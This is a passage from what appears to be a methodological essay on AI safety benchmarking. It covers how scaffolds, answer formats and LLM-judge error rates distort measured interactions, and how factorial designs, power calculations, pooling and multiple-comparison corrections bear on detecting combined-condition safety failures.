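To check, Gringras recorded the text that reached each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The original question contained answer options in 75 of them, but options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker call, 3 of 148 inputs to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions. The final call received the options and had to match the workers' answers to them.

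The next step was to put the options back. On 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and BBQ, the models gave this many correct answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
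| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to account for most of the loss in Opus and none of it in Llama. These estimates are rough, with an interval of 4 to 67 percent for the share of the loss recovered in GPT-5.2. The new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account, which may have helped by itself.

Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop in scores under map-reduce. When five models reasoned step by step in a single call, with the answer options in view, their scores on a similar set of 200 questions changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

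A company that runs these models through this scaffold would still see the lower scores. But much of the 7.3-point drop comes from the scaffold discarding part of the question, which a developer could fix without changing the model.

### The same questions in two answer formats

Gringras then tested answer format directly. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. These percentages of answers were safe or correct:

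| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Models looked safer on all three safety benchmarks, but less knowledgeable on MMLU, when questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. The effect of format also depended on the model. On the sycophancy benchmark, where higher scores mean less sycophancy, GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1 to 60.0 percent with open-ended questions, while Opus rose from 42.1 to 75.0 percent. The change in format therefore moved Opus ahead of GPT-5.2 as the least sycophantic of the five models.

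In this experiment, the models answered each question both directly and through a scaffold that gave every worker the whole question. The scaffold made little difference within either format. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. This fits the explanation that map-reduce lowered scores mainly by breaking up the question.

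The gaps between formats combine differences in the models' behavior with differences in scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark would have raised the open-ended score on MMLU too, but that score fell. However, the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on only some.

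The BBQ gap has also changed between versions of the study. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account by Gringras, put it at 16.2 points. The open-ended rate was 99.2 percent in both versions, but the multiple-choice rate was revised from 83.0 to 94.3 percent.

### Small shares of variance and large effects

Researchers often summarize a factorial design by the share of variance each factor explains. In this study, the benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5 percent. A reader could easily conclude from these figures that scaffolds are unimportant.

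The figure is small partly because each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a share p of responses is safe, the variance of the outcomes is p(1 − p). The overall safe rate was about 74 percent, which gives a variance of 0.194. The safe rates for the four ways of calling the model (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent) have a variance of 0.00086 around their mean, or 0.4 percent of the total, which is close to the published figure. Even a factor that moved the safe rate from 45 to 55 percent in every cell would explain only 1 percent of the variance.

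The 0.5 percent also covers only the average effect of each scaffold, in which opposite effects cancel out. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5 percent. The interaction among model, scaffold and benchmark, which includes the opposite changes in Opus and Llama, explained about 0.8 percent. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst ways of calling the model differed by 47.5 points.

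In direct use, 90.8 percent of answers were safe on BBQ and 33.8 percent on sycophancy, but these benchmarks measure different things and may differ in difficulty. The 15.1 percent therefore does not mean that the choice of benchmark affects safety 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

Gringras also asked whether an average over the four benchmarks would be a reliable safety score. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares lasting differences between models with differences that depend on which benchmarks and scaffolds the tester happened to choose:

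G = variance of lasting differences / (variance of lasting differences + variance due to the choice of tests).

G is the share of the variation in the models' average scores that reflects differences between models that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, or about a quarter.

The 95 percent interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879, mainly because only five models had complete data, so the average could be anything from useless to very reliable. The estimate gives a developer no good reason to base a release decision on a single safety score, though it does not prove that such a score is meaningless.

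More benchmarks would probably raise G. At a G of 0.25, the variance due to the choice of tests is three times the variance due to lasting differences between models, and most of it arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Tripling the number of benchmarks would cut that part to a third, making the two variances about equal and G about 0.5. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

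### How a judge can create or hide an interaction

Scoring can distort an interaction even when the judge is accurate overall. Suppose a cell's true unsafe rate is p. The judge catches a share s of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The measured unsafe rate is then

m = sp + f(1 − p).

If a judge catches the same share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags the same share f of safe ones in every cell, it multiplies every difference in unsafe rates between cells by s − f. With s at 90 percent and f at 2 percent, an interaction of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.8. The judge would not reverse the interaction or create one where none exists.

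The danger comes from error rates that differ between cells. In one invented example, the true unsafe rate is 10 percent in all four combinations of framing and context, and the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe responses everywhere. It flags 2 percent of safe responses in three cells but 12 percent in the fourth, perhaps because it mistakes dark scenes in long stories for harmful advice. In another example, fiction late in a conversation really is more dangerous, but the judge catches only 30 percent of the unsafe responses there:

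| Unsafe rate | Plain, first message | Fiction, first message | Plain, after twenty turns | Fiction, after twenty turns | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real interaction: true | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| No real interaction: measured | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 19.8% | +9.0 |
| Real interaction: true | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% | +10 |
| Real interaction: measured | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.2% | −0.2 |

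The judge labels about 95 percent of responses correctly in both examples, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. A catch rate of 30 percent is plausible, since the judge did even worse in Liu and colleagues' human check of responses to a request to continue.

Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's errors differ between conditions, not on its pooled accuracy. Even a small difference can reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version raises a system's true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65 percent. If the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognize good answers from the new version, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

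### Errors in programs that read answers

Programs that score answers can cause the same problem. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two products on questions about AI. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter and treated the word "I", in sentences such as "I can determine that", as answer option I. It made many more of these errors with one product because that product's answers averaged 765 characters, while the other usually gave just a letter. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points.

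The share of unreadable answers can also differ between cells. For Gemini 3 Pro on multiple-choice questions, the program found no valid answer in 1.0 percent of direct responses and 3.4 percent of ReAct responses. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points when the analysis left them out. For Opus with map-reduce, 5.7 percent of answers were unreadable, and leaving them out reduced the loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

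An early version of the study used keywords to identify refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. Keyword matching tends to misclassify long, explanatory refusals as partial help, and scaffolds tend to produce longer text. When a language model rescored the responses, four of five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or became much weaker. For example, keyword matching had flagged information leaks in 39.3 percent of 407 intermediate calls, while the language model flagged them in 4.4 percent.

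### How the judge's instructions change the results

When a language model acts as a judge, the wording of its instructions affects its labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge was told to assess a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 sets to label the same responses from six models to 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

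The measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the judge's instructions, while the rate for GPT-4.1 stayed between 3 and 6 percent. The gap between the models could therefore be 10 or 32 points, even though their responses stayed the same. Most of the variation came from rewording instructions without changing their type, which moved DeepSeek V3's rate by as much as 20.1 points.

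Zhang's results even contain a crossover. Assessing responses as a whole rather than claim by claim raised DeepSeek V3's average harmful rate by about 7 points but lowered MiniMax M2's by about 2.

The effect of the judge's instructions also depended on the harm category. The measured rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment did not vary at all. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, so they strongly influenced the overall rates. A tester who compared copyright with harassment could change the gap between them by nearly 40 points by rewording the judge's instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions gave the most accurate results. This analysis also used only one judge model.

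Other judges may respond differently to the same change of wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judges labeled 141 responses by four models, using several wordings of the instructions. These sources contributed most to the uncertainty in the average safety score:

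| Source of uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wording affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording on its own | under 0.5% |

Wording had almost no effect on average, but its effect clearly depended on the judge. This is consistent with Zhang's large differences if a phrase that makes one judge stricter makes another more lenient. Messing's percentages describe the uncertainty in an average, where most of the random variation between single responses cancels out, so they aren't comparable with Gringras's variance shares.

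A judge that adds the same number of points to every cell shifts the average but doesn't change the differences between cells. Disagreement between judges about particular responses is a bigger problem for measuring interactions, because the disputed responses may cluster in a few cells. In AILuminate, most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about a few borderline cases.

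Adding test questions doesn't remove this uncertainty if the same judge labels all the answers. In Messing's safety and political ideology tests, conventional standard errors, which leave out variation from the judge and its instructions, were 53 to 70 percent too small. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error for AILuminate, at nine times the cost.

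The interaction between judge and instructions is also large outside safety. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four judges rate the quality of texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, with nine prompting methods. The judge explained 8.7 percent of the variance in about a million scores, the prompting method 1.2 percent, and their interaction 5.6 percent. Writing the judge's instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

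The texts were identical, so this crossover came entirely from the judges and their instructions. Part of Gemma's increase may reflect its unusually low scores with the basic English prompt. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some languages, so poor translations could explain some of the decreases.

### Exchanging the judges of five benchmarks

Published benchmarks usually come with their own scoring method, which makes it hard to tell whether two results differ because of the prompts or the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by pairing the prompts from each of five benchmarks with every benchmark's scoring method. They generated one response per prompt from each of 13 open models and scored that response with all five methods.

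The scorer from ForbiddenQuestions was far stricter than the other four. It labeled 97.4 percent of responses to its own prompts unsafe, while the others labeled between 12 and 45 percent of them unsafe. It treated nearly any answer as a failure, whereas the most lenient scorer required specific harmful details.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points. The evidence for this difference is modest, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models (P = .05). The effect of the scorer also depended on the prompts. Scorers disagreed most about responses to prompts from HarmEval, whose developers selected for toxic language, and least about responses to prompts from StrongREJECT, whose developers selected for requests with specific, checkable answers.

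The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks under most combinations, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places. Agreement also depended on the harm category. The average correlation between rankings from different benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy (1 would mean identical rankings). In the cases with the most disagreement, scorers differed on, for example, whether explaining how data breaches expose people counts as harmful help. An apparent interaction between model and harm category may therefore hold across benchmarks for fraud, but appear or disappear depending on the benchmark for privacy.

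### Telling scoring errors from real effects

Human labels are the most direct way to find out whether an interaction comes from the judge. People label a random sample of responses from each cell without knowing which cell a response came from. The tester can then estimate s and f for each cell and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction and how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. In the first invented example, the correction converts the measured 19.8 percent for late fiction back to (19.8 − 12) / (90 − 12) = 10 percent.

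The correction works only if the error rates come from the cell being corrected. If the tester used the average false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent in all four cells, the false interaction would grow from 9 to 10.5 points. Using error rates from another model can distort the result in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a correction may suit one model better than another, which makes comparisons more fragile than single scores. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's results only for cases that the labeled sample covers.

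Labeling 100 responses in each of 200 cells would take 20,000 human labels. But an interaction between two factors with two levels each depends on only four cells, so checking one suspicious result would take 400. Statistical methods can also combine a small set of human labels with a large set from a judge. The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) included judges that favored one group. Tests on uncorrected scores found too many false differences, while tests corrected with human labels kept false positives near the intended rate.

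Some errors can be found without labels. Gringras found the misread "I" by comparing answers with their scores, after an analysis with hundreds of alternative statistical choices had missed it. Counting the unreadable answers in each cell and analyzing the data with and without them would reveal a problem like the one with Gemini. A control task can also help. No scaffold significantly lowered scores on 500 questions about AI, so the scaffolds had not simply made the models worse at every multiple-choice test.

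A tester can also give the same responses to a second judge. Any change in the result must then come from the scoring, and an interaction that disappears with the new judge needs human review. Agreement between the judges has to be checked within each benchmark or cell. When GPT-5.2 rescored 200 of Gringras's responses, it agreed with the original labels 90 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.95 for TruthfulQA but only 0.49 for XSTest and OR-Bench. Two judges can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

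## Experiments that can detect interactions

Even an accurate judge can't reveal an interaction in combinations of conditions that nobody tested. To measure one, a tester has to vary several factors in the same experiment. The argument for doing this comes from farming. In 1926 John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, advised that "only one question should be asked at a time". Ronald Fisher, a statistician on his staff, replied in the same journal with *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), calling the rule "wholly mistaken" and arguing for testing several factors together. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, notes that Fisher could not yet point to a single successful experiment designed this way. By 1935, many national research organizations were using the method.

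One argument for a full factorial design, which tests every combination of factor levels, is that it estimates effects more precisely from the same number of responses. Suppose a tester can collect 800 responses for the three two-level factors in the invented example of fraud and self-harm requests. One-factor-at-a-time testing uses four cells, the baseline and one for each change, with 200 responses each. The estimated effect of fiction therefore compares 200 responses with 200. The full factorial design has eight cells with 100 responses each. Four cells contain fiction, so the comparison is 400 with 400, and the same 800 responses also measure the effects of category and context. One-factor-at-a-time testing would need 1,600 responses to match that precision.

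The factorial comparison estimates the main effect of fiction, the difference between the marginal rates for fiction and plain questions. Because it averages over both categories and both contexts, it applies to more situations than a comparison at one baseline. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, called this "a wider inductive basis". The tester can also use the eight cells to calculate every interaction among the three factors.

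The disadvantage of a full factorial design is the number of responses it requires. Ten two-level factors make 1,024 cells. The earlier example of ten harm categories, five framings and four contexts has 200 cells, but adding two answer formats, two system prompts and three languages would make 2,400. At 100 responses per cell, that is 240,000 responses, many of them at the end of long conversations.

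The order of the tests matters too. If a tester ran all the plain questions on Monday and all the fiction on Friday, and the developer updated the model in between, the update would look like an effect of framing. Running the prompts in random order, like the randomization Fisher's essay recommended for field plots, spreads any such change across all the cells.

### Half fractions and aliasing

A fractional factorial design saves money by testing only a chosen part of the cells. Suppose a model fails 80 percent of the time on fictional self-harm requests after twenty turns and never fails elsewhere. A tester who can afford only four of the eight cells could choose either of these halves:

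| Harm category | Framing | Context | True unsafe rate | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Plain question | First message | 0% | A |
| Fraud | Fiction | First message | 0% | A |
| Fraud | Plain question | After twenty turns | 0% | A |
| Self-harm | Fiction | After twenty turns | 80% | A |
| Fraud | Plain question | First message | 0% | B |
| Self-harm | Fiction | First message | 0% | B |
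| Self-harm | Plain question | After twenty turns | 0% | B |
| Fraud | Fiction | After twenty turns | 0% | B |

Both halves are balanced. Each level appears in two of the four cells, and each pair of levels from different factors appears in one.

In half A, the two cells with fiction average 40 percent and the two with plain questions average zero, so fiction seems to have an effect of 40 points. The same calculation gives 40 points each for self-harm and long conversations. The true main effect of each factor is only 20 points. Across all eight cells, for example, fiction averages 20 percent and plain questions average zero.

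The other 20 points come from an interaction. In half A, fiction appears only with fraud in a first message or self-harm after twenty turns, while plain questions appear only with the two opposite pairings. The comparison between fiction and plain questions is therefore also a comparison between pairings of category and context. Statisticians call two effects aliased when a design can't separate them. Averaged over both framings, the interaction between category and context is 40 points, and half A adds half of it to the effect of fiction:

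20 + 40/2 = 40 points.

Half B subtracts the same amount, which gives 20 − 40/2 = 0. A tester who ran only half B would see no failures, because the only failing cell is in half A. No analysis of half B's four cells could distinguish this model from one that never fails.

Half A reveals the failure but not its extent. Its four results would be the same if the model also failed in every half B cell that combines two of the riskier levels. Separate effects of 40 points can't fully explain the results, because they would imply an unsafe rate of −40 percent for plain fraud questions in first messages. With smaller effects, though, the implied rate is often possible, so this check can't rule out separate effects. Running half B would complete the full design and settle the matter.

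### Resolution

The resolution of a fractional design indicates which kinds of effects it aliases. It is the smallest total number of factors in any pair of aliased effects, written as a Roman numeral. The half fractions above alias a main effect (one factor) with a two-factor interaction, so their resolution is III. At resolution IV, main effects can be aliased with three-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions with each other. At resolution V, two-factor interactions are not aliased with each other or with main effects, but some are aliased with three-factor interactions.

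*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a resolution V design to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five settings for training small language models, including network depth and batch size. This design confounds each two-factor interaction only with a three-factor interaction, but the study used these runs only to find main effects. It left interactions to a follow-up experiment with the batch size fixed.

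When factors have many levels, testers can skip a smaller share of the cells. A full analysis of the 200-cell example estimates an overall average, 16 numbers for main effects, 75 for two-factor interactions and 108 for the three-factor interaction. To estimate everything except the three-factor interaction, a tester would need at least 1 + 16 + 75 = 92 cells.

### When a fraction is a reasonable risk

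Fractional designs rely on patterns that statisticians have often seen in experiments. Usually only a few of the possible effects are large. Main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Interactions also tend to involve factors that have main effects.

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) measured how often effects were active, meaning too large to dismiss as noise, in 113 published data sets, mostly from science and engineering. About 40 percent of main effects were active, compared with about 11 percent of two-factor interactions. A two-factor interaction was active about a third of the time when both factors had active main effects, less than 5 percent of the time when only one did, and about 0.5 percent of the time when neither did.

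A single bad cell fits neither of the first two patterns. Textbooks usually put effects on a common scale by halving two-factor interactions and dividing three-factor ones by four. On that scale, the model that fails in only one of eight cells has three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction of 20 points each, so all seven possible effects are active and equally large. Liu and colleagues' finance results, with rates of 0, 0, 0 and 66.4 percent, are a two-factor example.

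Safety training may make this shape more common. Developers look for failures, often one factor at a time, and train the model against the ones they find, which would tend to remove large main effects first and leave failures in combinations that nobody tried. Safeguards that back each other up have a similar result. A crossover interaction can also break the third pattern, since opposite effects of equal size leave no main effect for the tester to detect. Li and colleagues studied mostly physical processes, which nobody had trained to pass single-factor tests, so their percentages are a weak guide to how often a fraction would mislead a safety evaluator.

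### How many responses an interaction takes

Testing the right cells is not enough if each gets too few responses. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the cost for a balanced experiment with two two-level factors. Let N be the total number of responses and σ the standard deviation of a single outcome. A main effect compares one half of the responses with the other, so its standard error is

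√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

An interaction combines four cell averages, each from N/4 responses. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of N, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many responses. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many. The textbook habit of halving interactions doesn't change this, because it halves the estimate and the standard error together.

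To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, called 80 percent power, an experiment needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 keep chance from pulling the estimate below that threshold more than one time in five. For an unsafe rate near 10 percent, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The number of responses for a 5-point main effect is then

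N = (2.8 × 2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,100.

The same calculation gives the other totals:

| Effect to detect | Size | Independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 5 points | 1,100 |
| Two-factor interaction | 5 points | 4,500 |
| Two-factor interaction | 2.5 points | 18,000 |
| Three-factor interaction | 5 points | 18,000 |

Clinical trials need the same increases in sample size. For a fixed main effect, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists a total of 664 participants to detect an interaction twice as large as the main effect, 2,656 for one of equal size and 10,624 for one half as large.

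An experiment that is too small can also lead testers to overestimate an interaction's size. With 1,100 responses, a tester has only a 10 percent chance of detecting a 2.5-point interaction. In Gelman's simulation, the estimates that reach significance average 2.4 standard errors, which in this example is almost 9 points, more than three times the true value.

Gelman treats an interaction half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default, but calls this an assumption about the subject under study. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also stresses that the expected size depends on the interaction's shape. If a framing has no effect in one context and a 40-point effect in another, the main effect is 20 points and the interaction is 40, so detecting either takes the same number of responses.

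Safety failures can follow this pattern, so the largest interactions take few responses to detect. About 34 responses per cell, or 136 in total, would give roughly 80 percent power to detect the 24-point interaction in the invented self-harm rates. The main difficulty with failures this concentrated is choosing the right cells to test, though sample size becomes the main difficulty when a combination raises the unsafe rate by only a few points.

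### What zero failures can show

Many cells in a safety test contain no failures, but that doesn't mean their true unsafe rates are zero. If a cell's rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A cell with no failures in 30 responses could therefore have an unsafe rate of up to about 10 percent. This upper limit is 3 percent for 100 responses, 1 percent for 300 and 0.1 percent for 3,000.

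Adding cells doesn't lower the upper limit on each cell's failure rate. If all 200 cells had 100 responses and no failures, the limit on the average rate would be 0.015 percent, but the limit on the worst cell would still be 3 percent. Picking out the cells without failures from a mixed set of results is riskier, because if 20 cells each had a true failure rate of 3 percent, about one would show no failures in 100 responses by chance.

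### Repeated prompts and long conversations

These calculations assume independent responses, but five responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between responses to one prompt and m is the number of responses per prompt, repetition divides the effective sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a cell contains 20 prompts with five responses each, and ρ is 0.5. The 100 responses then carry as much information as about 33 independent ones, so observing zero failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 9 percent instead of 3. If all five responses to a prompt always had the same outcome, the 100 responses would carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit would be 14 percent.

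Evaluators can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which treat all responses to a prompt as a group. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analyzing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) in reporting that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent responses.

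Replies within a conversation are related too, because each becomes part of the context for the next. Sixteen unsafe replies could all follow from one early mistake. A tester can treat the whole conversation as one observation, or model how its turns depend on each other.

Whether repeated samples help depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. NIST, the US standards agency where they work, gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83 percent. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but their accuracy varied more between questions. On logic problems, they were less consistent on the same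 question, but their accuracy varied less between questions. Extra responses per question would therefore reduce more of the uncertainty for the logic problems, while new questions would help more with the table problems. A safety tester who wants a result to hold for requests that users haven't sent yet should usually spend the budget on more prompts.

### Borrowing information between cells

A mixed-effects model, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend, can handle these groups directly. In its simplest form, it adds one term to the logistic regression described earlier:

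ln(odds) = a + bx + cz + dxz + u.

The conditions x and z and their interaction d mean the same as before. The new term u represents how easily each prompt draws out a failure. Its values are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero, and fitting the model estimates the curve's width. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that military testers use similar terms for days so that their conclusions apply beyond the few days of a trial.

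Hierarchical Bayesian models treat the cells' rates as related. They use partial pooling, which pulls each cell's estimate toward the general pattern, most strongly where data are scarce. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, partly because a single difficult task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, which leaves evaluators with few results per task.

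Pooling can reveal differences that noise would otherwise hide. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a simulated comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which had few questions. A standard interval for the difference ran from −5.9 to 1.0 percentage points and included zero, although the models did differ. A hierarchical model reduced the influence of the small task's noise.

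It also allows very large experiments in which most combinations are missing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted such a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in 9 benchmarks. These results cover at most 4 percent of the possible combinations of task, AI model and scaffold. The statistical model includes a term for how well each AI model and scaffold work together on each benchmark.

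The danger for safety testing is that pooling can smooth away the one cell that matters. Suppose the 200 cells together suggest that unsafe rates cluster around 2 percent, and that this pattern carries as much weight as 50 responses. The pooled estimate for a cell with x failures in n responses is then (1 + x)/(50 + n):

| Result in the cell | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 10 | 30% | 6.7% |
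| 30 failures in 100 | 30% | 20.7% |
| 300 failures in 1,000 | 30% | 28.7% |
| No failures in 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Not tested | none | 2.0% |

If most cells really are alike, a cell with three failures in ten trials may just reflect bad luck, and 6.7 percent is a sensible estimate of its failure rate. But if safety training has left a few isolated cells with high failure rates, and this is one of them, the estimate hides the problem. The estimate for an untested cell comes entirely from the assumption that it resembles the others.

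A tester can fit the data with and without pooling and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether language models help beginners with five laboratory tasks, did this and chose a pooled model because that model better predicted results left out of the fitting. But this check measures average accuracy, so a model could pass it and still be badly wrong about one cell. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates would show readers where the two disagree, and a large gap is a good reason to collect more responses in that cell.

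### Many comparisons and choices made in advance

An analysis of 200 cells creates many chances for false alarms. If none of the 75 two-factor interaction terms were real, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce almost four significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.07 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, but detecting a given interaction with 80 percent power then takes about 2.3 times as many responses as without the correction.

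The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one whose P value is no larger than its threshold. Under suitable conditions, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5 percent. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* applied it to ten tests, covering five factors under each of two training budgets, and four of the factors passed under both budgets.

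Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no such correction because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling does pull estimates that are extreme by chance back toward the average. How well this works depends on the pattern the model assumes, and a model that prevents false alarms by shrinking every extreme cell's estimate will also shrink the estimates for real failures.

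Corrections can't account for comparisons that nobody reports. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests that many published interactions arose when researchers got a disappointing result and then split the data by one variable after another until something became significant. Testers could do this with safety data in many ways, such as by merging harm categories or redefining a "long" conversation. They can prevent it by pre-registering the cells, the scale, the judge, the exclusion rules and the threshold before collecting any responses. They can still explore the data afterward to find possible interactions, as long as they test those interactions on new data.

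Data Colada also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. Suppose fiction raises the unsafe rate by 5 points after twenty turns (P = .04) and by 4 points in first messages (P = .10), each with a standard error of 2.4 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, which is 1 point with a standard error of 3.4. These results provide no evidence that conversation length changes the effect of fiction.

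### A two-stage plan

Trying to settle everything in one experiment can discredit statistical design. Box recalls in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* that chemists and engineers at the British company ICI derided statistical designs in 1948 because they had tried one without success, a single experiment planned to test all combinations of many factors. Working in stages costs less, because the first results show where to spend the rest of the budget.

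For the 200-cell example, the tester could start with 30 requests in each harm category and write each one in all five framings and four contexts. One response to each version gives 30 responses per cell and 6,000 in total. The tester flags any cell with three or more unsafe responses. The chance of a flag depends on the cell's true rate:

| True unsafe rate | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
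| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 27% | 99% |

If nearly all cells had a rate of 1 percent, the screen would flag fewer than one of them on average. Testers can also use the same data to find weaker patterns that span several cells, because each pair of category and framing has 120 responses and each pair of framing and context has 300. A tester who couldn't test all 200 cells could screen a fraction of them, or use a covering array to include every pair of levels in far fewer tests. Either approach would provide less information about any single combination.

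Suppose the screen flags five cells, including self-harm requests framed as fiction after twenty turns. The second stage needs new requests because cells are flagged partly by chance. A cell with a true failure rate of 2 percent is flagged only if it fails at least three of 30 requests, so its observed rate would be at least 10 percent. New requests also show whether the failure extends beyond a few oddly worded prompts.

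For each suspect, the tester runs a small factorial experiment around the flagged cell. Here, the tester presents self-harm requests as plain questions and as fiction, in first messages and after twenty turns, with 200 new requests per cell and one response to each version. The five suspects take 4,000 responses, which brings the total to 10,000. Collecting 200 responses in every cell from the start would have taken 40,000.

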